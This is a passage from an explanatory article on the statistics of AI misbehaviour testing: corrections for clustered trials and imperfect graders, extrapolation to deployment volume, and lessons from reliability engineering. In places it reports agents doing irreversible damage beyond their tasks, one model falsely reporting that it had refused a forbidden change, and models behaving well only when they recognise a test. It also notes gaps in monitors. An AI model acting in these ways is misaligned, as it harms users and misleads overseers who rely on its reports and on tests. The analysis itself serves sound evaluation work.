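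The behaviours in a card are rarely independent, because several often come from the same scenarios. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is below 87%, but the average number is still two. Fisher's test produces fewer false alarms for very rare behaviours, because with equal samples of 100 or more trials it can't find a difference significant at the 5% level unless the behaviour occurs at least six times across the two models.

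Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, with "a few minor regressions". One was in how easily the model follows harmful instructions in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Small regressions like these would often appear by chance even if no behaviour had got worse, but they could also be real.

The simple correction for several zero counts, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, also works here. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it multiplies only the smallest p-value by the full number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues used Holm's method across their safety comparisons, which raised the p-value for counts of 6 against 1 from 0.116 to 0.579.

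The p-value for the gap between DeepSeek and GPT in the same study also needs correcting, because this gap is the largest of six possible gaps among four models. Multiplying the p-value of 0.0066 by six gives 0.04, which is only just below 0.05. The calculation also assumes that all the cases are independent.

Correction makes real changes harder to detect. With 40 behaviours, the simple correction requires each uncorrected p-value to be below 0.00125. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% in any one of them then takes about 9,850 trials per model, compared with 4,670 for a single two-sided test. Developers can avoid much of this increase by naming one or two main comparisons before the test and treating the rest as exploratory.

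Astra's drop in severe misconduct would still be statistically significant if OpenAI had picked it from 40 comparisons, with a p-value of about 0.008 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The results for individual kinds of misconduct are less certain. OpenAI tracks 11 categories and reports that flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were more frequent for Astra than for Sol. It doesn't give the counts in its text, so readers can't tell whether the increase is due to chance. OpenAI could find out by running both models on new tasks and testing only that category, which would need no correction.

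## Correcting for dependent trials and mistaken graders

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent and the grader is always right. System card tests often break both assumptions, but a reader can roughly correct for both with a few more numbers.

### Samples that share a scenario

The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how similar the outcomes are among trials that share a scenario, prompt or template. It is 0 when the trials are independent and 1 when every sample of a scenario has the same outcome, in which case ten samples give no more information than one.

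Even a small ρ matters for rare behaviour. If the true rate is p and one sample of a scenario shows the behaviour, a second sample of the same scenario will also show it with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 1% and ρ at 0.1, that probability is 10.9%, about eleven times the average rate.

The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the observed rate. For m trials per scenario, it is

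design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect includes m − 1 because each trial is correlated with the m − 1 others in its scenario. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate of the rate.

Suppose a developer samples 30 scenarios 10 times each and finds no events in the 300 trials. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 1%. If the correlation between trials of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, the effective sample size is 158 and the bound rises to about 1.9%. If the scenario fully decides the outcome, the effective sample size is only 30 and the bound is 9.5%. Readers can't tell which of these bounds applies if the card reports only "0 of 300".

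Larger groups make the problem worse. In Kaur's example of 25 prompts per template with ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample is only 29% of the nominal one. However many times a developer samples each scenario, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ. With 30 scenarios and ρ at 0.1, that limit is 300. A developer who runs 300 different scenarios once each reaches an effective sample size of 300 with only 300 trials, provided the scenarios aren't just rewordings of one another.

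Intervals around rates above zero widen too. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 60 of AISI's 499 samples, which apparently came from 100 scenarios with five runs each. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the interval would widen from 9–15% to about 7–17%.

Readers need the correction to draw conclusions about the wider pool of scenarios, but not about these 30 alone, because repeated samples of a fixed scenario can be independent of each other.

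### Choosing a correlation when nothing happened

A test with no events can't be used to estimate ρ. The estimate compares how much the rates differ between scenarios with how much they would differ by chance. If every scenario has a rate of zero, there are no differences to compare, and the usual formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zero events can result from 300 independent trials or from 30 scenarios that each determine the outcome of all their trials, and the results would look the same.

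The developer therefore has to estimate ρ from other data. An older model may have failed on some of the same scenarios, or a milder form of the behaviour may have occurred often enough to show how it clusters. Neither source is guaranteed to have the same ρ as the behaviour in question, so it is safer to give the bound for several values.

Setting ρ = 1 gives a useful worst case, which is the rule of three applied to scenarios instead of trials, or roughly 3/30 in the example. This upper bound holds for any ρ, as long as the scenarios are independent.

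### Beta-binomial models and clustered standard errors

The effective sample size is only a rough substitute for a proper model. The design effect describes the variance of a rate, so a binomial formula with 158 trials may not give the right chance of seeing no events. Kaur therefore advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is meant for a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

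The beta-binomial model does this by giving each scenario its own chance of producing the behaviour. These chances follow a beta distribution across scenarios, with parameters a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that one scenario stays clean through m samples is

[b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1) / (a + b + m − 1)]

For 30 scenarios, the reader raises this probability to the power of 30 and finds the average rate that makes the result 5%. If ρ is 0.1, a + b is 9 and the average rate is 1.4%. The next table compares the two methods for the clean test of 30 scenarios with 10 samples each.

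| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 107 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic here. Much of the extra variance comes from scenarios in which the model misbehaves several times, but a clean result depends only on whether it misbehaves at all. The beta-binomial bound isn't exact either, because it assumes a particular distribution of misbehaviour rates across scenarios. With ρ at 0.1, other distributions give bounds between about 1.1% and 1.5%, which is a small difference compared with the effect of not knowing ρ.

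When a test does find events, clustered standard errors don't require an assumption about the shape of the distribution of rates across scenarios. Miller recommends them in his guide to error bars for questions that come in related groups. With equal numbers of samples per scenario, the clustered standard error is the standard deviation of the scenarios' rates divided by the square root of the number of scenarios.

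Suppose the 300 trials contain 15 events, an observed rate of 5%. The ordinary standard error is 1.3 percentage points. If the events fall in 3 scenarios, 5 in each, the clustered standard error is 2.8 points, which implies a ρ of about 0.4. If 15 scenarios have one event each, the clustered standard error is 0.9 points. The total count is the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results by scenario to tell them apart.

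Clustered standard errors have the same problems with rare events as the normal interval. They are also unreliable when there are few scenarios or when only one or two scenarios produced any events. In the concentrated case above, the normal 95% interval runs from −0.5% to 10.5%.

### The Claude 2 card

An early system card shows why developers have to say how trials are grouped. Kaur recounts that Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported results on 328 held-out harmful prompts. In four cases, the model's response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

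But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses, and the card doesn't report how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful responses and the other prompts had none, the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card reports only that the attack worked in about half of the sampled responses on one of the four prompts.

Users receive responses, so the rate per response is closer to what they would experience if their prompts resembled the test. Both rates are valid, but it would be a mistake to divide the 4 prompts by the 1,640 responses, because they are counts of different things.

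### Damage in some runs but not others

*No Task Fails Every Time* (August 2026) provides unusually detailed data on how misbehaviour clusters. It covers 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 office administration tasks, such as updating contracts or reassigning customer cases. Most tasks had 8 or 16 runs per model, and one had 32 for the larger models. Every run started from a fresh copy of the database. A program compared the database before and after the run and recorded damage if the agent had made a change outside the scope of its task that could not properly be undone.

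The cleanest results come from five models that played no part in designing the tasks. These models had 1,088 runs across 100 combinations of model and task. All 48 cases of damage came from 7 of these combinations, and even the one with the highest rate produced damage in only 12 of its 16 runs.

These results rule out independent runs with one common rate, which would have spread the damage across many more combinations. They also rule out the task deciding the outcome, because some combinations would then have failed in every run. The study estimates ρ at 0.21 for the 100 combinations and at 0.12 for a separate set of models used in development. With ten samples per scenario, these values give design effects of about 2.9 and 2.1. Both estimates of ρ combine several models, so they are only a rough guide to its value for a single model.

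Among the 13 combinations in the study's development set that had produced damage, the estimated ρ was zero. The raw estimate of the variance between combinations was negative, which is impossible for a real variance, so the software set it to zero. A reported ρ of zero from a small set is therefore weak evidence of independence. For comparison, the study cites 0.48 from another agent test, ClawsBench, but that figure describes continuous scores rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

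Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 224 runs, or 2.2%, but all five were on one of the twenty tasks, in which the agent had to stop because a change lacked the required approval. That task had 32 runs, while most others had 8, so giving every task equal weight would lower the rate to 0.8%. An ordinary confidence interval for 5 of 224 doesn't account for this clustering.

On the approval task, Opus 4.6 did damage in about 16% of runs. At that rate, there is about a one in four chance of seeing no damage in 8 runs, and it would take 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Another model, Qwen3-32B, did no damage in 8 runs of one task, then did damage in one of a further 16.

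The data can't fully establish the title's claim. In the main confirmatory part of the study, none of the 5 combinations that produced damage failed every time, which is compatible with up to 45% of such combinations always failing. The tasks were also built to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the results show that misbehaviour can be intermittent, but not how often it would be intermittent in agents' ordinary tasks.

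### Correcting the flagged rate

The same study found a problem that more repeats would not solve. On the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs but wrote that it had refused. A grader that relied on the agent's final message would have counted all 12 as safe.

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is p, the flagged rate is

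flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the real events the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply this formula to language-model graders. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller set of cases that people have also labelled.

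If the grader flags nothing, a cautious reader can ignore false alarms and divide the upper bound by the grader's sensitivity. For 0 of 300 and a sensitivity of 70%, the bound is 0.99% / 0.7, or about 1.4%. With this grader, a developer would need 427 trials without a flag to show that the true rate is below 1%, compared with 299 for a perfect grader. If the trials are also correlated, the corrections multiply. With ρ at 0.1 among the flags, the rough bound of 1.9% becomes 2.7%.

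False alarms matter more when the grader flags something. Suppose it flags 5 of 1,000 trials, or 0.5%, and its specificity is 99.5%. A model that never misbehaved would also be expected to produce 5 flags, so the corrected rate is zero. But the upper bound on the flagged rate is about 1.05%, so with a sensitivity of 70% the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

The next table shows the corrected rate when a grader flags 1% of trials.

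| Specificity | Corrected rate at 70% sensitivity | Corrected rate at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.43% | 1.11% |
| 99.9% | 1.29% | 1.00% |
| 99.5% | 0.72% | 0.56% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% |

A change of 20 percentage points in sensitivity has less effect here than a change of half a point in specificity. When a behaviour is rare, almost every trial is a non-event, so a tiny false-alarm rate can produce as many flags as the behaviour itself. To show that specificity is above 99.5%, people would have to label 598 non-events and find that the grader had flagged none of them. Showing that it is above 99.9% would take 2,995.

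The correction also makes the estimated rate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J², where J is the grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A J of 0.7 makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, and a J of 0.2 makes it five times as large. The corrected rate can even be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one. This is most likely when the calibration set is small, so a developer should publish both rates.

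### How often graders are wrong

Developers rarely publish their graders' error rates, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives several for the monitor that rates misconduct by its coding agents. The monitor caught 100% of the sabotage examples in one set and 99.1% in another. OpenAI also ran it ten times on each of 21 real internal transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, the second-highest level, and it rated them at severity 3 or above 97.6% of the time.

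That percentage fits 205 of 210 classifications, but those classifications came from just 21 transcripts. The five misses could all have come from one transcript or from five different ones. Even if the monitor had caught every transcript every time, 21 transcripts would only be enough to establish that its sensitivity is above about 87%. Mowshowitz, in his review of the card, reads the result as 20 of 21 transcripts, but that would be 95.2%.

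Sensitivity also depends on what the monitor has to find. On 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline severity 3, it reached that rating 69% of the time. To estimate how the monitor would handle new kinds of misconduct, OpenAI removed each known category from the monitor's instructions in turn and reran it on examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. A developer that counts only severity 3 flags could therefore miss most severe misconduct of a kind it hadn't anticipated.

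Mowshowitz similarly concludes that the monitor will catch flagrant misconduct of the expected kinds and may miss the rest. The figures support this, and they also imply that no single sensitivity is right for the correction. If a test of 300 independent trials finds no misbehaviour, the upper bound on the rate is about 1.0% at 97.6% sensitivity, 1.4% at 69% and 2.0% at 50%.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a much worse result for an automated check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. All three authors work for the company that built the agent. In one batch, people who read the full transcripts found nine recurring problems, such as mishandled order confirmations, and the automated check had caught two of them. In a later batch, the check flagged none of 100 conversations, while reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

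The language model did notice some of these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check that decided whether a conversation passed never used its notes or scores. That check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. This is weak evidence about how well language models recognise misbehaviour, and ordering errors are very different from sabotage. But it shows that a developer needs to measure the sensitivity of the whole grading process, because that process produces the published count.

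Zhang and colleagues also point out that the Rogan-Gladen formula fails when the flagged rate is zero. The corrected rate is then zero or negative, whatever the grader's sensitivity. A reader can still divide the upper bound on the flagged rate by the sensitivity, but only if there is good evidence that the sensitivity is well above zero. There is no such evidence for a grader that caught none of 23 known defects, so a flagged rate of zero from that grader puts no useful limit on the true rate.

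### Adding a few human labels

Developers can get much of the benefit of human grading without having people read every transcript. The easiest step is to have people check every flag, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed events to estimate. Reviewing Astra's 34 severe flags, for example, would take far less time than reviewing all 54,218 tasks.

To estimate how many events the grader missed, people also have to label a random sample of the trials it did not flag. Suppose a grader flags 100 of 10,000 trials, and reviewers confirm 60 of the flags. They read 500 of the 9,900 unflagged trials and find one real event. Scaling that up gives about 20 missed events, for a total of about 80, or 0.8% of trials. If they had found none, the upper bound on missed events would still be about 59, so the total could be as high as 119, almost twice the number of confirmed events.

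*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes more general methods for combining a small set of human labels with a large set of model labels. One of them, the efficient influence function estimator, uses the human labels to estimate the chance that a trial is a real event given the grader's verdict. It averages those chances over all the model-graded trials, then corrects the average by the average error on the human-labelled trials. All such methods rely on the human-labelled trials resembling the rest. A calibration set made up of blatant cases would make the grader seem better at detecting subtle ones than it is.

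A study of scientific peer review shows how to allow for correlated trials and grader errors together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. In calibration, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers calculated their intervals by repeating these steps 10,000 times:

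1. Draw 82 papers at random from the 82 in the study, allowing repeats, and keep all the pairs from each paper together.
2. Calculate the share of pairs that the model marked as similar.
3. Draw new values for sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the small calibration set.
4. Apply the Rogan-Gladen correction.

The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. For a misbehaviour test, scenarios would replace papers. The method suits fairly common behaviour. With a specificity of 91/94, or 96.8%, the correction turns any flagged rate below 3.2% into zero, and most misbehaviour rates in system cards are lower than that. The method also can't give a useful interval for a test with no flags, because redrawing the same zeros always gives zero.

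### When the grader treats two models differently

Grader errors can make the difference between two models look smaller or larger than it is. If the grader raises the same number of false alarms for both, the relative difference looks smaller. For example, if 20 of the severe flags for each of Astra and Sol were false, the real counts would be 14 and 53, a reduction of 74% instead of 53%. If the grader raises more false alarms for one model, two equal models can look different. With a true rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80% for both models, a specificity of 99.5% for one and 99% for the other would give flagged rates of 1.3% and 1.8%.

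For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed, generated new final replies and graded them for several kinds of deception. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 Thinking in some categories and worse in others, and it appeared to fabricate facts more often. OpenAI suggested that removing the personal details may cause false positives in the fabrication category, and that these may affect the two models differently. It said it would investigate.

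The explanation is plausible. If the process deletes a name or a date from a conversation, a reply that relies on it could look like an invention, and a model that refers back to such details more often would be wrongly flagged more often. The card also reports different rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking in the real conversations and the regenerated ones, which is evidence that the method has errors of this general kind. But OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for either model, so the explanation is untested. OpenAI also offers it only for a category in which the new model looked worse, although differing errors could just as easily have produced some of the improvements.

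Mowshowitz argues that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its own test has to assume the worst case. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't give the best estimate of the rate. OpenAI could get a better estimate by having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from both models, without knowing which model wrote each reply. Ideally, they would have access to the original conversations under suitable privacy controls. OpenAI could then correct each model's rate using the grader's sensitivity and specificity on that model's replies.

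## Carrying a bound from the test to deployment volume

A small rate in a test can still mean many events after release, because people use popular models far more often than developers test them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that typical tests use hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models receive billions a day. Two short formulas connect these scales if real use resembles the test.

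### Expected events and the chance of at least one

If the true rate is p and the behaviour could occur in N uses, then

expected events = N × p

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second formula subtracts from 1 the chance that all N uses are clean. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of events. If that number is 0.1, the chance of at least one event is about 10%. At 1 it is 63%, and at 3 it is 95%.

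The next table applies both formulas to 100 million uses and adds the chance that a test of 300 independent trials would find nothing.

| True rate | Chance of 0 events in 300 trials | Expected events in 100 million uses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99.97% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | Almost 100% | 1 | 63% |
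| 1 in a billion | Almost 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Never occurs | 100% | 0 | 0% |

A result of 0 in 300 has an upper bound of about 1%, so across about 100 million interactions it is compatible with anything from no events to about a million. The million is the highest count the test does not rule out, not a forecast.

A count above zero also gives a lower limit. For example, the interval around Astra's rate of severe misconduct in the simulated Codex tasks implies about 450 to 880 cases per million tasks of the same kind.

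The formula for expected events works even if the uses are dependent or have different rates, provided p is the average rate. The chance of at least one event is more sensitive to dependence. If events tend to come in bursts, the same expected number falls on fewer occasions, so the chance of seeing none is higher.

Jones and colleagues give each prompt its own elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled for that prompt shows the behaviour. To get the chance of at least one event, they multiply together every prompt's chance of producing no event and subtract the product from 1. With 1,000 prompts, the expected number of events is one whether each prompt has a probability of 0.1% or one prompt always produces the behaviour and the rest never do. The chance of at least one event is 63% in the first case and 100% in the second.

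### Choosing the number of uses

N should count only the uses in which the behaviour could occur. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) cites a December Bloomberg report that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user makes at least one request a week, ChatGPT receives more than 1.2 billion requests a week.

Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, uses OpenAI's data to show that practical advice accounts for 28.1% of requests, writing for 21% and coding help for 4.6%. A model can invent a fact in almost any of these, so for fabrication N is close to the total. It can falsely claim that its code passed a test only when someone asks for help with code. On these figures, there are at least 55 million such requests a week, so N reaches 100 million in under two weeks. This estimate is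 rough because the two sources may not cover exactly the same users.

Other behaviours, such as deleting files without permission, need an agent that can act. For these, N is the number of tasks that people give to such agents. Sostav also reports that OpenAI has over 100 million paying subscribers and is extending Dots, an agent that works through a computer and connected apps, to more of them. If 100 million people each gave an agent one task a week, N would be 100 million a week.

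N also has to use the same unit as the test. If a trial was a complete agent run, N should count complete tasks, not the messages within them.

A developer also has to choose the period over which to count deployment volume, and that volume usually changes. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about a third between February and December 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people also use the product more often over time. An N based on the week of release could soon be too low.

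### What ruling out an event would take

After n clean trials, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, so the upper bound on the expected number of events in N uses is about 3N/n. To bring that bound below one, a developer needs more than 3N clean trials.

| Upper bound on expected events in 100 million uses | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3 million |
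| 1 | 300 million |

By the same rule, 300 trials without an event can limit the expected number of events to below one for only about 100 uses. Even Apollo Research's 20,000 runs without a falsified label would be compatible with about 15,000 events in 100 million similar uses.

Even if the expected number of occurrences is below one, there can be up to a 63% chance that the behaviour occurs at least once. To reduce that chance to 5%, a developer would need about 58N clean trials, or 5.8 billion for 100 million uses. A grader that misses some events raises all these requirements. If it catches only 70% of them, the requirement of 3N clean trials rises to about 4.3N.

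Unlike an aircraft, a language model is easy to copy, so a developer can run many trials at once. The main obstacle is cost. If a trial costs as much as a use, 3N trials cost three times as much as a deployment of N uses.

### Predicting the next N uses

A Bayesian calculation gives the chance of no events in the next N uses directly. With a uniform prior, after n clean trials, it is

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

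The formula follows from Laplace's rule of succession. After n clean trials, the next one is clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, the one after that is clean with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. In the product of N such fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator.

Under a uniform prior, if 300 trials are clean, the chance that the next 300 uses are also clean is 301/601, or about one half. The same is true for any number of clean trials, provided the number of further uses is about equal to it.

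This answer depends heavily on the prior, especially when N is large. The table gives the chance of no events after 300 clean trials for three of the priors discussed earlier.

| Next uses | Uniform | Jeffreys | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 87% | 97% |
| 300 | 50% | 71% | 93% |
| 3,000 | 9% | 30% | 79% |
| 100 million | 0.0003% | 0.2% | 28% |

In the last row, the three readers' answers range from almost no chance to more than one in four, even though they all saw the same test.

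### How reliability engineers met the same limit

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades before language models. In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, used the formula for the probability of at least one event to calculate how often a flight computer would fail, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

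They then looked for shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs. They applied this to six real programs and found that just discovering the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never fail together. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. They add that a century of testing could easily miss joint failures that are a thousand times as common as the independence calculation suggests. A developer who multiplies a model's misbehaviour rate by the share of cases its monitor misses assumes independence too, which would be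 wrong if the model's worst conduct is also the hardest to recognise.

Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: accept a more modest requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Engineers would then have to use extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning to choose between methods such as voting and formal verification, which checks a program against its specification by mathematical proof.

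Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They found that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for some time without failure has a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failure. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who wants even odds of surviving a million hours after testing for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

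Requirements this strict can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. This is the same N × p calculation, and it implies roughly 100 million hours of flying (10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1).

They also examined whether other evidence could fill the gap, including mathematical proofs and the developer's record on earlier products. With no other prior knowledge, a method that had succeeded on all five earlier projects would have a 6/7 chance (about 86%) of succeeding on the next. Combining such evidence with a long clean test helps, but not dramatically. More practically, they advised designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software, for example by adding separate, simple safety mechanisms. British nuclear guidelines took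 this approach by never letting engineers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A claim at that level needs about 30,000 clean trials, which some tests can reach.

Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This is compatible with the earlier results, which concern extremely low failure rates.

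The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far they would have to drive to demonstrate that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Given the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

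Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulation, accelerated tests, scenario tests and mathematical modelling, followed by pilot studies on real roads. They also want regulators to plan from the start to revise the rules as evidence comes in. Even with this, they expect some uncertainty about safety to remain when the cars go on sale.

Pilot studies suit language models too. If a developer has seen n uses without an event and extends the release by another n, the upper bound on expected events in the extension is about three. This bound holds only if the developer would notice an event and the new users resemble the earlier ones.

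### When a low rate is acceptable and when one event matters

Cars that only just met the 275-million-mile target could still kill about 33,000 people a year in the United States, where people drove nearly 3 trillion miles annually. Kalra and Paddock chose the target because human drivers were already killing that many. Showing that fewer than one death a year should be expected across all American driving would take about 9 trillion miles without a death.

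Many kinds of model misbehaviour can be judged by a similar comparison. If a coding assistant overstates its confidence or doesn't report a failed search, the total harm is roughly the number of events multiplied by the harm of each. A developer can compare that total with the benefits, or with the record of an older model or a human worker. A test with a few thousand trials may be enough, because it can distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, and that difference matters. The rate can still be unacceptable at a large enough volume, but the decision doesn't require proof that the behaviour never occurs.

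For other behaviours, Jones and colleagues warn that a single failure can be catastrophic. Helping someone make a chemical weapon is an example. The relevant figure is then the chance of at least one failure, which is close to 100% when the expected number of failures is much above three. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 million opportunities, the true rate must be below about one in 2 billion, which no realistic test can establish.

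The more promising options are to reduce N or the harm of each event. A developer that gives a dangerous capability to a small group of vetted users may cut N from millions to thousands. For 1,000 uses, 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to keep the bound on the expected number of events to about one. A separate safeguard that blocks a harmful action can also make a single model failure less serious, as in the nuclear example, but the developer has to test whether the model and the safeguard tend to fail together.

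### When test and use differ

All these calculations assume that the test trials and the real uses come from the same pool. Jones and colleagues state this assumption in their forecasts. In a defence of the self-driving car argument that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini explains that the statistics also assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

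If some real uses are of a kind that the test didn't cover, the rate in use is an average of two rates:

rate in use = (1 − s) × covered rate + s × uncovered rate

Here s is the share of uses that the test didn't cover. Suppose s is 1%, and the model misbehaves in 10% of those uses and never in the others. The overall rate is then 0.1%, or 100,000 events in 100 million uses. Even a million trials on the covered uses would produce no events, and the resulting upper bound would apply only to the rate in those uses.

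Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Engineers could not convert a result from one environment to another because they had no way to measure how demanding an environment was. The environment can also change after the test. According to Rijo, writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21%, so a set of prompts that matched traffic in 2024 would now contain too many writing requests.

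Deliberate misuse also breaks the assumption. An average rate describes prompts that arrive more or less at random, but an attacker looks for a prompt that works and can then share it. If people use a prompt with a 50% success rate a million times, the behaviour will occur about 500,000 times, however rare it was among the test prompts.

The assumption also fails if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises half of 300 trials as tests, always behaves well in those, and treats the rest like real use. Observing no misbehaviour then gives an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%, because only about 150 trials were informative. If it recognises every trial, the bound describes only how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested. Running 30,000 such trials would lower that bound to 0.01% without putting any limit on the rate in real use.

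Correcting for recognition is difficult because developers can't observe it reliably. A model's output may mention being tested even when its behaviour is unaffected, or omit any mention when the model has recognised the test. The scenarios that offer the clearest opportunity to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise. If so, discarding the recognised tests would leave the bound too low.

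## Estimating rates too low to appear in a test

A test with 300 clean trials barely distinguishes a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion, and a test large enough to do so is often too expensive. Some researchers therefore measure how close each prompt came to causing the behaviour, rather than only counting events. Others make the behaviour more common and then correct their estimate for the increase. A developer with access to real conversations can also replay hundreds of thousands of them.

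### How close each prompt came to a failure

A count of harmful responses doesn't show how likely each prompt was to produce one. Suppose two prompts each produced a harmless response, but the first would produce a harmful one once in 100 attempts and the second once in a billion. Both add zero to the count, but the first is much stronger evidence that the model will produce harmful responses after release.

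Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use this difference to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. The forecast starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, its own chance of producing the behaviour, and has five steps:

1. Draw evaluation prompts from the same pool as the prompts expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
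3. Take the ten highest scores. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest represents the worst 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest represents the worst 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

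The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extending the line never implies a probability above 100%. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The theory applies only to the extremes, so they use only the ten highest-scoring prompts.

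Suppose the ten highest elicitation probabilities among 1,000 prompts range from 0.01% to 0.1%, and their scores lie exactly on a line. The score is −2.22 for 0.01% and −1.93 for 0.1%, so it rises by about 0.29 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
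| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% | Forecast |
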